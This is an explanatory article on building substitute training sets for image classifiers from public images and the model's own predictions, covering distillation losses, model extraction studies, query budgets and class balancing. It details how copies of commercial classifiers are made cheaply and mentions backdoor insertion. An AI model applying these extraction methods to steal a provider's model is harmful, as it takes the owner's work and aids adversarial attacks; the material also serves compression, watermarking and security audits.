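# Building substitute training data for an image classifier from public images and the model's own predictions

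## What a substitute dataset is and when one is needed

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as kinds of traffic sign or types of blood cell. Engineers train it on thousands or millions of labelled pictures. The finished classifier runs without those pictures, and they are often unavailable later. For example, a hospital may withhold its scans, or a company may sell the model and keep the archive. A *substitute dataset* replaces the missing pictures with public photographs or generated pictures, each paired with the trained classifier's own prediction for it.

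The *target model* is the classifier whose original training images are unavailable, and a *substitute model* is a separate model trained on the substitute dataset to imitate it. Researchers interested in shrinking models call the two the teacher and the student, while those interested in theft call the target a victim or an oracle and the substitute a copycat or a clone. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on copying models and preventing it, found half a dozen names for the substitute dataset alone, including "fake dataset" and "thief dataset".

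### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for this work, takes 150,528 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer.

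The last layer yields one raw score per class, called a *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z₁ to z_K are the logits for K classes, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a photograph logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. A *hard label* keeps only the top class, cat, while a *soft label* keeps all three probabilities and so also records that the picture is closer to a dog than to a truck. Either one is a *pseudo-label* if it comes from a model's prediction and no person has checked it.

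The probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes on the list, so given a picture of a teapot, the same classifier still divides the full probability among cat, dog and truck. This is a defect in a classifier, but it also makes a substitute dataset possible. Every image gets some label, and even the label of an irrelevant image depends on the target model's weights and so carries a little information about them.

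Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program runs a labelled image through the network and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a truck. The program then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (the *gradient*), moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times with other images. With soft labels the procedure is the same, but the loss becomes −Σ y_k log p_k, where y_k is the probability that the soft label gives to class k and p_k is the probability that the network gives to it. *Fine-tuning* is training that starts from the weights of an already trained model,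 and it usually takes far fewer images than the original training did.

### Who needs a substitute dataset

The images are usually missing for ordinary reasons. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) cites patients' privacy and companies' ownership of data they paid to collect, and gives the example of Facebook's DeepFace, which was trained on four million confidential face images. *Close Shortcut Wins Long* (2026) adds the difficulty of storing the data.

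Owners who want to watermark a model often lack its training images. A watermark here is a trained response to a *trigger*, a fixed visual mark. The model outputs a chosen class whenever the trigger appears, and the owner can later demonstrate this response to prove where a suspicious copy came from. *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes several parties in this position. One is a publisher selling models that its users uploaded. Another is a company that fine-tuned somebody else's general-purpose model. The operator of a central server in federated learning may also want to watermark the shared model, but participants train it on their own data and the server only combines their updates.

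Compression is the other common case. A large classifier may be too slow for a phone, and its developer wants a smaller model with the same behaviour. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) considers an organisation that can publish its trained model but not the private data behind it. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026), however, calls compression without any original data "not really practical", because whoever compresses a model usually has some data for checking the result and could train on a few of those images. This objection is fair for a firm compressing its own model. It is weaker for the cloud providers and phone makers considered in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019), which convert other people's models and would have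 to ask each customer for data.

A company that sells predictions may also want to audit its own service to learn how good a copy of its model a customer could make within a given *query budget*, the number of images the customer may send for labelling. The company has to reproduce what such a customer would do, so it also needs a substitute dataset.

Copiers have two kinds of motive, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call theft and reconnaissance in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A thief wants a working model without the cost of building one, or without the provider's fees and daily limits. Someone engaged in reconnaissance wants to study a copy to find inputs that will fool the original. A different hostile use is to plant a *backdoor*, a trained response to a trigger that is technically the same as a watermark but is put there to misuse the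 model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that an attacker who alters a finished model may leave no clear sign in the training data, so an auditor who inspects only the data can miss the change.

### What each level of access permits

What anyone can do with a target model depends on how much of it they can see. Three levels cover most of the work.

| Access | What the user gets for each image, or holds | What becomes possible |
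|---|---|---|
| Top label only | The name of the highest-ranked class | Hard labels, counting images per class, training a copy, checking for a watermark |
| Probabilities | A number for every class | Also soft labels, choosing images by the model's confidence, and a more efficient search for images typical of a class |
| Full weights | The model file itself | Also exact gradients, internal statistics, and fine-tuning, hence inserting a watermark or a backdoor |

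Papers usually call access to outputs alone "black-box" and access to the weights "white-box". Jagielski and colleagues divide output access more finely, with separate levels for a label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all scores, and raw logits. Logits contain slightly more information than probabilities because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities softmax produces. For the cat photograph, logits of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0.

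The most important practical distinction is between copying a model and changing it. Copying doesn't require the model's weights, because the copier trains a new model using labels from the old one. Someone who already has the weights would train a substitute model only for another purpose, such as compression. Inserting a watermark or a backdoor by fine-tuning does require the weights, because it changes the target model itself, which a customer of an online service can't do by sending it images. In Yu and colleagues' method, the owner needs the weights only once, to insert the watermark, and can later check for it by sending marked images to the suspect model and counting how often it returns the chosen class.

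Recent methods have narrowed the gaps between the levels of access. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) generates training images from smooth random noise using only the target model's logits, and reports results comparable with those of methods that read the weights. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses only the target model's top labels. It trains a preliminary substitute model on those labels, then takes soft labels from the substitute, whose internals are accessible. These soft labels are the substitute's guesses, not the target model's own probabilities, so they recover only part of the missing information.

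### Which images, and what "data-free" means

Images are *in-distribution* for a target model if they come from the same kind of source as its original training set, and *out-of-distribution* if they do not. For a face recogniser, portraits from another collection are close to in-distribution, and photographs of bridges are out-of-distribution. The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues uses four categories: the original data, data from the same problem domain, natural data from other domains, and artificial data. Artificial data may be close to in-distribution or far from it. Random noise resembles no photograph, while faces from a good image generator may be closer to the original set than any public collection of landscapes.

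Authors use the term "data-free" in three senses, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what a method requires. In the loosest sense, it means *no original data*. Nayak and colleagues call their setting data-free but use existing public datasets, including photographs of house numbers. *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* also uses collected data unrelated to the model's main task.

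Some papers use the term more strictly, to exclude real images. Vo and colleagues synthesise every image, starting from random noise at several scales. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) also reserves the term for artificial images, but its images come from Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on a vast number of real ones.

In the strictest sense, "data-free" means using no data of any kind, so no substitute dataset is needed. Nagel and colleagues wanted to store a model's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. They cite a case in which naive conversion reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, from 70.9% to 0.1%. One cause is that weights within a layer can differ enormously in size, so rounding them on a common scale turns the small ones into zeros. Their method enlarges some weights and shrinks the matching ones in the next layer,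 which leaves the output unchanged. It then estimates the remaining error from numbers already stored in the model, without passing any image through the network. The attack in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* also uses no data. It changes a few parameters directly, without retraining. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes this attack alongside the one that uses irrelevant images. Both are called data-free, but only the second involves collecting a dataset.

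Nayak and colleagues point out that some methods called "data-free" still depend on statistics that someone saved while the original images were available. A model owner who did not save those statistics cannot use these methods.

### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two ways to grade a substitute model. *Accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly. *Fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same label as the target model, whether that label is right or wrong. For example, two substitute models, A and B, might each label ten test images, five of cats (C) and five of dogs (D).

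| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Target model | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | C |
| Substitute A | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | C |
| Substitute B | D | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |

The target model misclassifies images 5 and 10, so its accuracy is 80%. Substitute A makes the same two mistakes, so it has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Substitute B also has 80% accuracy, but it gets images 1 and 6 wrong instead. It therefore disagrees with the target model on four images, and its fidelity is only 60%. A flawless classifier would have 100% accuracy and 80% fidelity. A thief would be satisfied with B, but an auditor who wants to know whether the target model's particular weaknesses have carried over to the copy needs to measure fidelity.

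Some papers report a third figure, the substitute's accuracy divided by the target model's. *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) uses this ratio when it reports that its copies reached at least 93.7% of the original performance using images from outside the problem domain. At that ratio, if the target model were 80% accurate, the copy would be about 75% accurate. The ratio doesn't show whether the two models make the same mistakes.

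Someone without the original data can measure fidelity on any images, because it requires only the target model's answers and no true labels, but the result depends heavily on the images chosen. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on the same data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, varying only the random elements of training. Agreement between the resulting models was 93.4% on ordinary test images and 60.2% on random noise. Even with the starting weights and the order of the images held fixed, agreement on the test images rose only to 93.7%, because graphics processors do not repeat their arithmetic exactly. Even a copier with the complete original training set would therefore have fallen short of perfect fidelity on this task. This figure is not a general ceiling, since copies of a house-number classifier reached 97.6% in the same paper.

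### The order of the work

The builder of a substitute dataset starts with an *image pool*, a collection of unlabelled pictures, which the target model labels. The builder uses these predictions to see which classes the pool covers well or poorly and chooses images accordingly, then crops, flips and otherwise alters them to produce more examples. If a class still has too few examples, the builder may try to recover *class patterns*, which are images or sets of features computed to show what the target model responds to in that class, or generate new images. The builder then uses the finished dataset to insert a watermark or to measure how vulnerable the model is to copying and tampering.

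The idea of training one model on another's predictions goes back at least to *Model compression* (Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006), which aimed to replace a large group of models with a single small one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained substitutes from top labels alone, in tests on models hosted under their own accounts. Correia-Silva and colleagues (2018) showed that random natural photographs could serve as the training images.

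## Turning the model's predictions into labels

To label an image pool, the builder resizes each picture to the dimensions the target model accepts, sends it to the model and stores the answer beside the picture. If the answer is a list of probabilities, p₁ to p_K, the hard label is the number of the most probable class:

c = argmax_k p_k

Here argmax means "the k that makes p_k largest". Training then pulls the substitute model's own probabilities, q₁ to q_K, towards the stored label.

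### The two loss functions

With hard labels, the loss is the cross-entropy of ordinary training, except that the target model's top class takes the place of a human annotator's label:

L_hard = −log q_c

This loss reaches zero only if the substitute gives class c a probability of 1, however evenly the target model divided its own probability among the classes.

With soft labels, the usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities lies from another:

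KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities p and the substitute's probabilities q is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. It equals Σ p_k log p_k − Σ p_k log q_k, and the substitute's weights affect only the second sum. Minimising the divergence therefore changes the weights exactly as minimising soft-label cross-entropy does.

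Soft labels have a practical weakness. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class, which *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) calls "peaky" output, and a label of that kind is almost a hard label. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes the standard remedy, which is to divide the logits by a *temperature* T greater than 1 before applying softmax:

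p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The substitute's logits get the same treatment during training, and the loss becomes

L_soft = T² · KL(p(T)‖q(T))

The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the gradients roughly in proportion to 1/T². Without it, a higher temperature would reduce the soft labels' influence on training relative to any hard-label loss used alongside them. After training, T is set back to 1. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives a three-class example in which the two losing classes have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, a difference too small to affect training much. A temperature of 3 changes them to 0.22 and 0.14.

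Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* that the formula can be computed from probabilities alone, which matters because an online service may not return logits. The logarithm of p_k differs from the logit z_k by a constant that is the same for every class, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The builder therefore raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides each result by their sum. For 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 at T = 3, the cube roots are 0.983, 0.342 and 0.215, and dividing by their sum gives 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, as in the example above.

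Zhu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and deer. With 50,000 in-distribution images, training with a temperature of 100 produced a copy with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for an older method without the temperature. The target model scored 95.0%. The calculation needs precise outputs, because if a service rounds to two decimals, many probabilities become exactly zero and their logarithms are undefined.

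### Two images with the same top label

Suppose a three-class target model returns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for one image and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for another. The hard label for both is class 1. The table shows how each loss affects an untrained substitute that gives every class a probability of one third. The "push" on each logit is the label minus the substitute's current probability, so training raises a logit when its push is positive.

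| | Confident image | Ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's output | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) |
| Hard-label loss | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Push from the hard label | (+0.667, −0.333, −0.333) | (+0.667, −0.333, −0.333) |
| KL divergence, T = 1 | 0.987 | 0.018 |
| Push from the soft label | (+0.647, −0.323, −0.323) | (+0.067, +0.017, −0.083) |
| Entropy of the soft label | 0.16 bits | 1.56 bits |

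The two losses have nearly the same effect for the confident image. For the ambiguous image, they differ in strength and partly in direction. Training on the soft label slightly raises the score for class 2, while training on the hard label lowers it as much as it lowers the score for class 3.

The last row gives the entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which measures the uncertainty in a list of probabilities and is at most 1.58 bits for three classes. A hard label discards this uncertainty by setting the entropy to zero. This changes little for the confident image, but for the ambiguous one it replaces almost complete uncertainty with certainty and also discards the fact that class 2 came a close second.

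The damage grows as training continues. If the substitute eventually outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the ambiguous image, its hard-label loss is 0.02, which looks like success, but its KL divergence from the target's actual output has risen from 0.018 before training to 1.69.

### Why a "wrong" label is useful

If a bird classifier labels a teapot "sparrow", then "sparrow" is the correct label for that image in the substitute dataset, because the dataset has to reproduce how the classifier labels images. Changing the label to match the image would make the dataset worse.

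Such labels can show where the target model separates two classes, even if the images belong to neither. Suppose the model reduces every picture to two numbers between 0 and 1, redness and roundness, and answers "apple" if their sum exceeds 1 and "pear" if it doesn't. It labels a fire engine with redness 0.9 and roundness 0.2 an "apple", and a green football with redness 0.1 and roundness 0.8 a "pear". Each label rules out many positions for the line between the classes, and enough labels locate it closely. A copy trained on them could then sort real apples and pears without any pictures of fruit in its training data.

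A real network's decision boundaries are curved, so labels from one region of image space are less informative about other regions. The argument holds only to the extent that unrelated photographs contain edges, textures and shapes that activate the same internal features as the original images.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, drew their images from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They sent 60,000 of these, chosen at random, to each of four target models and trained copies on the returned probabilities. The targets and copies were all ResNet-34 networks, a common 34-layer design, and started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

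| Target model's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

Orekondy and colleagues found the pairs of images and labels "semantically incoherent" for classes with no counterpart in the pool, yet the copies recognised many of those classes at test time. Some of the errors were also sensible, such as mistaking one comic-book character for another. The 1% figure makes the bird result look slightly more surprising than it is, because ImageNet contains many birds of other species. The eye-disease copy had no similar images to learn from, and it lost the most accuracy relative to its target, but it still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing.

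The *Copycat CNN* experiments of 2018 had already worked without using probabilities. In a larger 2021 follow-up, Correia-Silva and colleagues pooled 3,088,392 photographs from ImageNet and Microsoft's COCO collection, kept only the target models' top labels, and balanced the classes by duplicating or dropping images. They copied seven VGG-16 classifiers. The copies reached 99.6% of the target's accuracy on handwritten digits, 98.1% on facial expressions, 100% on 30 kinds of traffic sign and 96.7% on 101 human actions. For most of the copies, accuracy leveled off at about 100,000 images, but the one for human actions needed about a million.

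To explain the result, Correia-Silva and colleagues plotted the target's internal features for original and unrelated images. The unrelated images lay around the clusters formed by the original classes. But for each original image, they had picked out the nearest unrelated images with the same label, so the plot shows only that some unrelated images land close to every class, not how many do.

### Where the reasoning fails

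*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) repeated the Knockoff Nets experiment and then changed its conditions one at a time. It confirmed the main result with copies of five targets, trained on 100,000 ImageNet photographs and each target's full probabilities. The copies reached between 75% and 97% of their target's accuracy.

How well the copies performed depended heavily on the image pool. When Atli and colleagues replaced ImageNet with retina scans, copies of the other four targets scored between 3.9% and 41.9%. The labels were still the targets' actual predictions, but the scans were so alike that they sampled only a small part of each target's function. Correia-Silva and colleagues had a similar failure with three million images of random pixels, which the target models labeled so unevenly that some classes got no examples.

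Shared starting weights also helped in the original experiment. Atli and colleagues built a five-layer traffic-sign classifier without ImageNet weights and copied it with a pre-trained ResNet-34. The target scored 91.5% and the copy 54.5%, whereas a copy of a pre-trained traffic-sign model had reached 94.8%. Similarly, a small ten-class photograph classifier scored 84.5% and its copy 61.4%. Copying with unrelated images therefore seems to work best when the two networks already respond to similar features, though the targets in this test also differed from the pre-trained model in design and training method.

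Even in a good pool, small changes to an image near a decision boundary can flip its hard label. If recompressing the ambiguous image from the worked example moved 0.03 of probability from class 1 to class 2, the output would become (0.37, 0.38, 0.25) and the hard label would change from class 1 to class 2. The substitute would then learn different labels for two nearly identical pictures. The soft labels would hardly differ, with a KL divergence of about 0.002 between them. A builder who sees only top labels can't tell which ones are this unstable without sending the model altered versions of the same picture.

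Dropping every uncertain image removes those near a decision boundary, which help locate it. Zhu and colleagues describe methods that deliberately alter images to make the target model uncertain. These images trace the boundary better, but the target's predictions for them are often wrong or ambiguous, which makes it harder for the copy to learn rules that generalise. When Orekondy and colleagues tested ways to choose images, favouring uncertain ones worked worse than favouring confident ones if the pool included the original data. But confidence gave almost no guidance with their eye-disease classifier, which was confident about every image.

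The target's mistakes are hard to copy even from in-distribution images. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained copies of three CIFAR-10 classifiers on 45,000 of the original images with top labels only, using the same network design each time. The copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the target's correct answers, but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. An auditor should therefore expect a copy to be least faithful on images the target misclassifies.

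### How much the probabilities add

Atli and colleagues also compared copies trained on full probabilities with copies trained on the top label alone.

| Target model's task | Target accuracy | Copy from probabilities | Copy from top labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| 200 bird species | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| 43 traffic signs | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
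| 5 grades of eye disease | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

The probability results here are mostly lower than in Atli and colleagues' reproduction, where the bird copy scored 70.9%, so the figures are best compared within a row. They attribute the losses to the number of classes. A top label for 256 classes carries at most 8 bits, while the full output contains 255 independent numbers. This explanation fits the losses for objects and birds, but it doesn't explain why the copy with ten classes lost 17.5 points while the one with 43 traffic signs lost less than one.

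Orekondy and colleagues found a milder effect on their own 256-class target. Copies trained on top labels kept 0.76 to 0.84 of the original accuracy at every query budget they tried. Copies trained on two probabilities per image kept 0.91, and those trained on five kept 0.96. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimals left 0.99. These figures suggest that returning only the top ten or twenty classes, as some commercial services do, would make a model little harder to copy, although Atli and colleagues expected otherwise. Withholding all probabilities has a larger effect, and some providers do it as a defence.

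Both sets of results seem to conflict with the near-perfect copies that Correia-Silva and colleagues made from top labels. This is probably because Correia-Silva and colleagues had far more images, about 30,000 per class even for the 101 human actions, whereas Atli and colleagues had an average of 500 per bird species. One top label shows only which side of a boundary an image falls on, but a great many together can show where the boundary lies. This explanation is a conjecture, since no one in these studies trained a copy of a 200-class model on millions of top labels.

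It is much clearer that probabilities help than how much they help. Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated 44 papers on copying image classifiers and reported that every paper comparing the two kinds of output got better copies from probabilities. They cite six such papers, including one by Atli and colleagues. Builders who can get probabilities should therefore store them, and researchers still do so by default. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses two standard copying procedures, one of which is Knockoff Nets, and both train on returned probabilities.

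### Counting queries

The query budget counts answers from the target model, not training steps, because the builder can store each answer and reuse it. Training for 100 passes over 50,000 labelled images takes 50,000 queries, one per image. If the builder makes a new crop of every image on each pass and queries the target for a label for each crop, the same training takes five million queries. At a dollar per thousand queries, this raises the cost from $50 to $5,000.

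Zhu and colleagues avoid extra queries by sending the target only the original image. They then give the substitute a crop of that image and train it to match the target's stored answer for the whole picture. This works as long as the crop still contains whatever determined the label. The builder has to query the target again to learn its answer to an altered image, or to get probabilities after storing only top labels. A new version of the target model makes all the stored answers out of date.

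Duplicating an image to fill a small class requires no extra queries. Correia-Silva and colleagues used the target model to label their whole pool before balancing the classes, so every photograph they dropped still counts as a query.

Unanswered queries can cost money too. Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial service that describes faces and returns nothing for a picture without one, so they sent only face images. They spent $30 in fees and obtained copies with 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. Correia-Silva and colleagues sent unrelated photographs to a commercial emotion recogniser and needed a million queries, about $1,000 at the price they cite, to reach 90.3% of its performance. They reached 96.2% with 1.5 million queries. The services and test images differ, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

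Raw query totals also don't account for the size of the target's training set, so Oliynyk and colleagues divide the number of queries by the number of images in that set. Orekondy and colleagues used about 2.6 queries per original image on the object classifier and 10 on the bird classifier, which had only 6,000 training images. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the methods that used no in-distribution images needed between 2 and 400 queries per original image. The method that used 400, which generates its own images, produced a copy with only 40.6% accuracy.

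A reported budget may leave out the images used to tune the training. Oliynyk and colleagues trained copies with budgets of 1,000 to 45,000 images, but chose the training settings based on the copies' scores on 5,000 other images. Measuring fidelity on those images requires 5,000 more predictions from the target model, five times the smallest budget.

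## Choosing images and balancing the classes

Retina scans were not a useful image pool for copying other classifiers, even with labels from the target model. Anyone building a substitute training set therefore needs to know how closely the pool must resemble the original training set and how evenly the target model's predictions must be spread over the classes.

### Comparing the pools

In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) compared twelve pools on six tasks. Their target models were ResNet-50s, which have 50 layers. For each target and pool, they trained a smaller network on the target's soft labels for 400 passes, then measured its accuracy on the target's original test images. The smaller networks started from random weights, so they lacked the head start that helped the Knockoff Nets copies.

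The pools included the six original training sets, each tried on the other five tasks as well, and photographs of food. Frank and Davis also split ImageNet into the classes that a target shared with it and the classes that it did not. Three further pools were artificial:

- *Shader images* are abstract, textured patterns drawn by 1,089 short graphics programs. Frank and Davis discarded frames that were blank or nearly so.
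- *Leaves* are random arrangements of circles, squares and triangles in flat colours.
- *Noise* is a random colour for every pixel. Frank and Davis matched its average and spread to the original images, which a builder without those images could only guess at.

Each substitute pool was capped at 50,000 images, and smaller pools were used whole. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the ResNet-18 substitute models.

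| Target's task | Target | Original images | Other ImageNet classes | Food | Shaders | Leaves | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 95.48 | 95.98 | 94.69 | 93.24 | 94.02 | 92.08 | 69.24 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 77.45 | 78.35 | 76.66 | 71.45 | 73.27 | 66.02 | 22.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 65.66 | 67.14 | 59.44 | 40.08 | 56.89 | 28.03 | 5.37 |
| 100 aircraft models | 91.27 | 89.62 | 83.91 | 70.54 | 69.21 | 40.71 | 1.11 |
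| 37 cat and dog breeds | 91.39 | 86.80 | 85.01 | 60.92 | 72.59 | 42.19 | 3.43 |
| 10 kinds of land use from satellites | 97.80 | 98.60 | 98.55 | 97.55 | 98.45 | 98.05 | 54.55 |

On the two ten-class tasks, almost any structured images worked. Training on shader images instead of the original images lost two points on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on the satellite task, although no shader image depicts a ship or a wheat field. The loss is larger when there are more classes or the classes look alike. It was 10 points on Tiny ImageNet, 14 on the breeds and 20 on the aircraft. A substitute trained on noise did no better than guessing on the aircraft.

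The three artificial pools are equally unrelated to every task, so the differences between them come from the images' visual features. Leaves have edges and corners, which noise lacks, and shader images add texture and far more variety. The early layers of a convolutional network respond to these features, which probably explains the order.

The pool of "unrelated" photographs probably still contained many dogs, because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds and only those shared with the pet classifier were removed. These dogs may have contributed a good deal to the 85.01% in that row.

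The comparison also mixes the kind of image with the number of images. Using 50,000 ImageNet photographs of the same breeds gave 90.65%, better than the original training set, which had only about 3,600 images. On the aircraft task, 3,900 ImageNet pictures of aircraft gave 71.98%, well below the 83.91% from 50,000 pictures of other things. Frank and Davis conclude that an in-distribution image is more useful for training than an out-of-distribution one. In a smaller test that supports this, cutting the set from 50,000 images to 20,000 balanced ones lowered the score by 0.9 points with CIFAR-10's own images and by 1.7 with shaders.

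Stronger target models are harder to copy with unrelated images. Frank and Davis repeated part of the experiment with two newer target designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, both started from ImageNet weights. Shader images gave 87.0% and 83.3% on CIFAR-10, but only 32.8% and 26.0% on the pet breeds, where the original images gave about 85%. Tripling the training time added a little over 7 points for the ViT-S target on both tasks. Frank and Davis infer that a stronger target affects how long training takes but not which pools are usable. That is believable for CIFAR-10, but on the breeds, adding 7 points to 26 still leaves a poor copy, and nobody has shown that further training would close the gap.

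### Measuring the balance

Before training anything, a builder can count how many images in the pool the target model assigns to each class. These counts form the *class histogram*. Frank and Davis summarise it in one number, the *normalised entropy*. If h_k is the share of the images that fall in class k, and there are K classes,

H_norm = −Σ_k h_k log h_k / log K

The value is 1 if every class receives the same number of images and 0 if one class receives them all. Frank and Davis call it "relative entropy", but that name usually refers to a different quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section.

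Suppose a target model has ten classes. If it assigns the pool equally to four classes and never predicts the other six, the normalised entropy is log 4 / log 10, or about 0.60. If it assigns half of the images to one class and splits the rest equally among the other nine, the numerator is ½ log 2 + ½ log 18 = log 6, and the normalised entropy is about 0.78. By this measure, the second pool is as balanced as one with six equally filled classes and four empty ones. In general, K raised to the power H_norm gives the equivalent number of equally filled classes.

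For the CIFAR-10 target, Frank and Davis measured 0.999 on the original images, 0.939 on shader images, 0.801 on Leaves and 0.711 on food. The worst pool scored 0.116, equivalent to 1.3 classes. This was apparently the aircraft photographs, nearly all of which the target would presumably label "airplane". The substitute trained on those photographs reached 11.39% accuracy, little better than guessing.

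The pools that made the best substitutes tended to have a normalised entropy near 1, but a high value does not guarantee a good result. On the aircraft task, shader images had a higher value than the best pool (0.854 against 0.805), yet they produced a substitute almost 15 points worse. On the satellite task, Leaves scored 0.653 and produced a substitute with 98.05% accuracy, while the worst pool scored 0.664 and produced one below 60%. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the images spread over the classes, but it does not measure how varied they are within each class.

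Normalised entropy also falls very little when a single class is missing. If one of ten classes is empty and the other nine are equally filled, it is 0.954, which is higher than the shader images' score on CIFAR-10. If ten of 100 classes are empty and the rest are equally filled, it is 0.977. A builder should therefore record the number of empty classes beside the normalised entropy.

### Filling the classes

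Frank and Davis balanced the larger pools with a simple procedure:

1. Run every image in the pool through the target model and sort the images by predicted class.
2. Fix an equal quota for each class.
3. Where a class has more images than its quota, draw that many at random.
4. Where it has fewer, repeat its images until the quota is full.
5. Where it has none, skip the class and draw more images from the others.

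For a set of 50,000 images and ten classes, the quota is 5,000 images per class. If one class has no candidates, the other nine get about 5,556 images each. A class with 30,000 candidates then loses most of them, while one with 400 has each image repeated about fourteen times.

The fifth step keeps the set at its planned size but leaves the missing class empty. The builder needs to note which classes are empty, because the substitute may never learn to predict them, and the other classes' soft labels will contain only a little information about them.

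An earlier procedure by Nayak and colleagues avoids repetition by drawing images from several public datasets in order, moving to the next when one runs out. They keep an image only if its predicted class is still below its quota, and they stop once every class is full or no images remain. The method needs one pass through the target model per image and no gradients. The same approach works with generated images, whose supply is not fixed. In *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation*, the generator keeps producing images, and the builder rejects those in classes that are already full.

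Rejected images still count towards the query budget. If only 1% of the pool falls in the scarcest class, finding 5,000 different images for that class takes about 500,000 queries. Stopping at 50,000 queries yields about 500, so each is repeated ten times to reach 5,000.

### What balance is worth

Nayak and colleagues tested the effect of balancing on small target models. They compared each kind of pool before and after balancing, using a substitute dataset about as large as the target's original training set. The table gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent, without augmentation.

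| Pool | Classes | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Uneven | 33.5 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
| Noise | Balanced | 70.2 | 31.3 | 5.4 |
| Rendered scenes of simple objects | Uneven | 46.6 | 36.6 | 5.2 |
| The same, plus simulated drone flights | Balanced | 66.4 | 47.2 | 8.8 |
| House numbers | Uneven | 80.9 | 40.5 | 17.6 |
| The same, plus Tiny ImageNet | Balanced | 81.6 | 64.9 | 45.2 |

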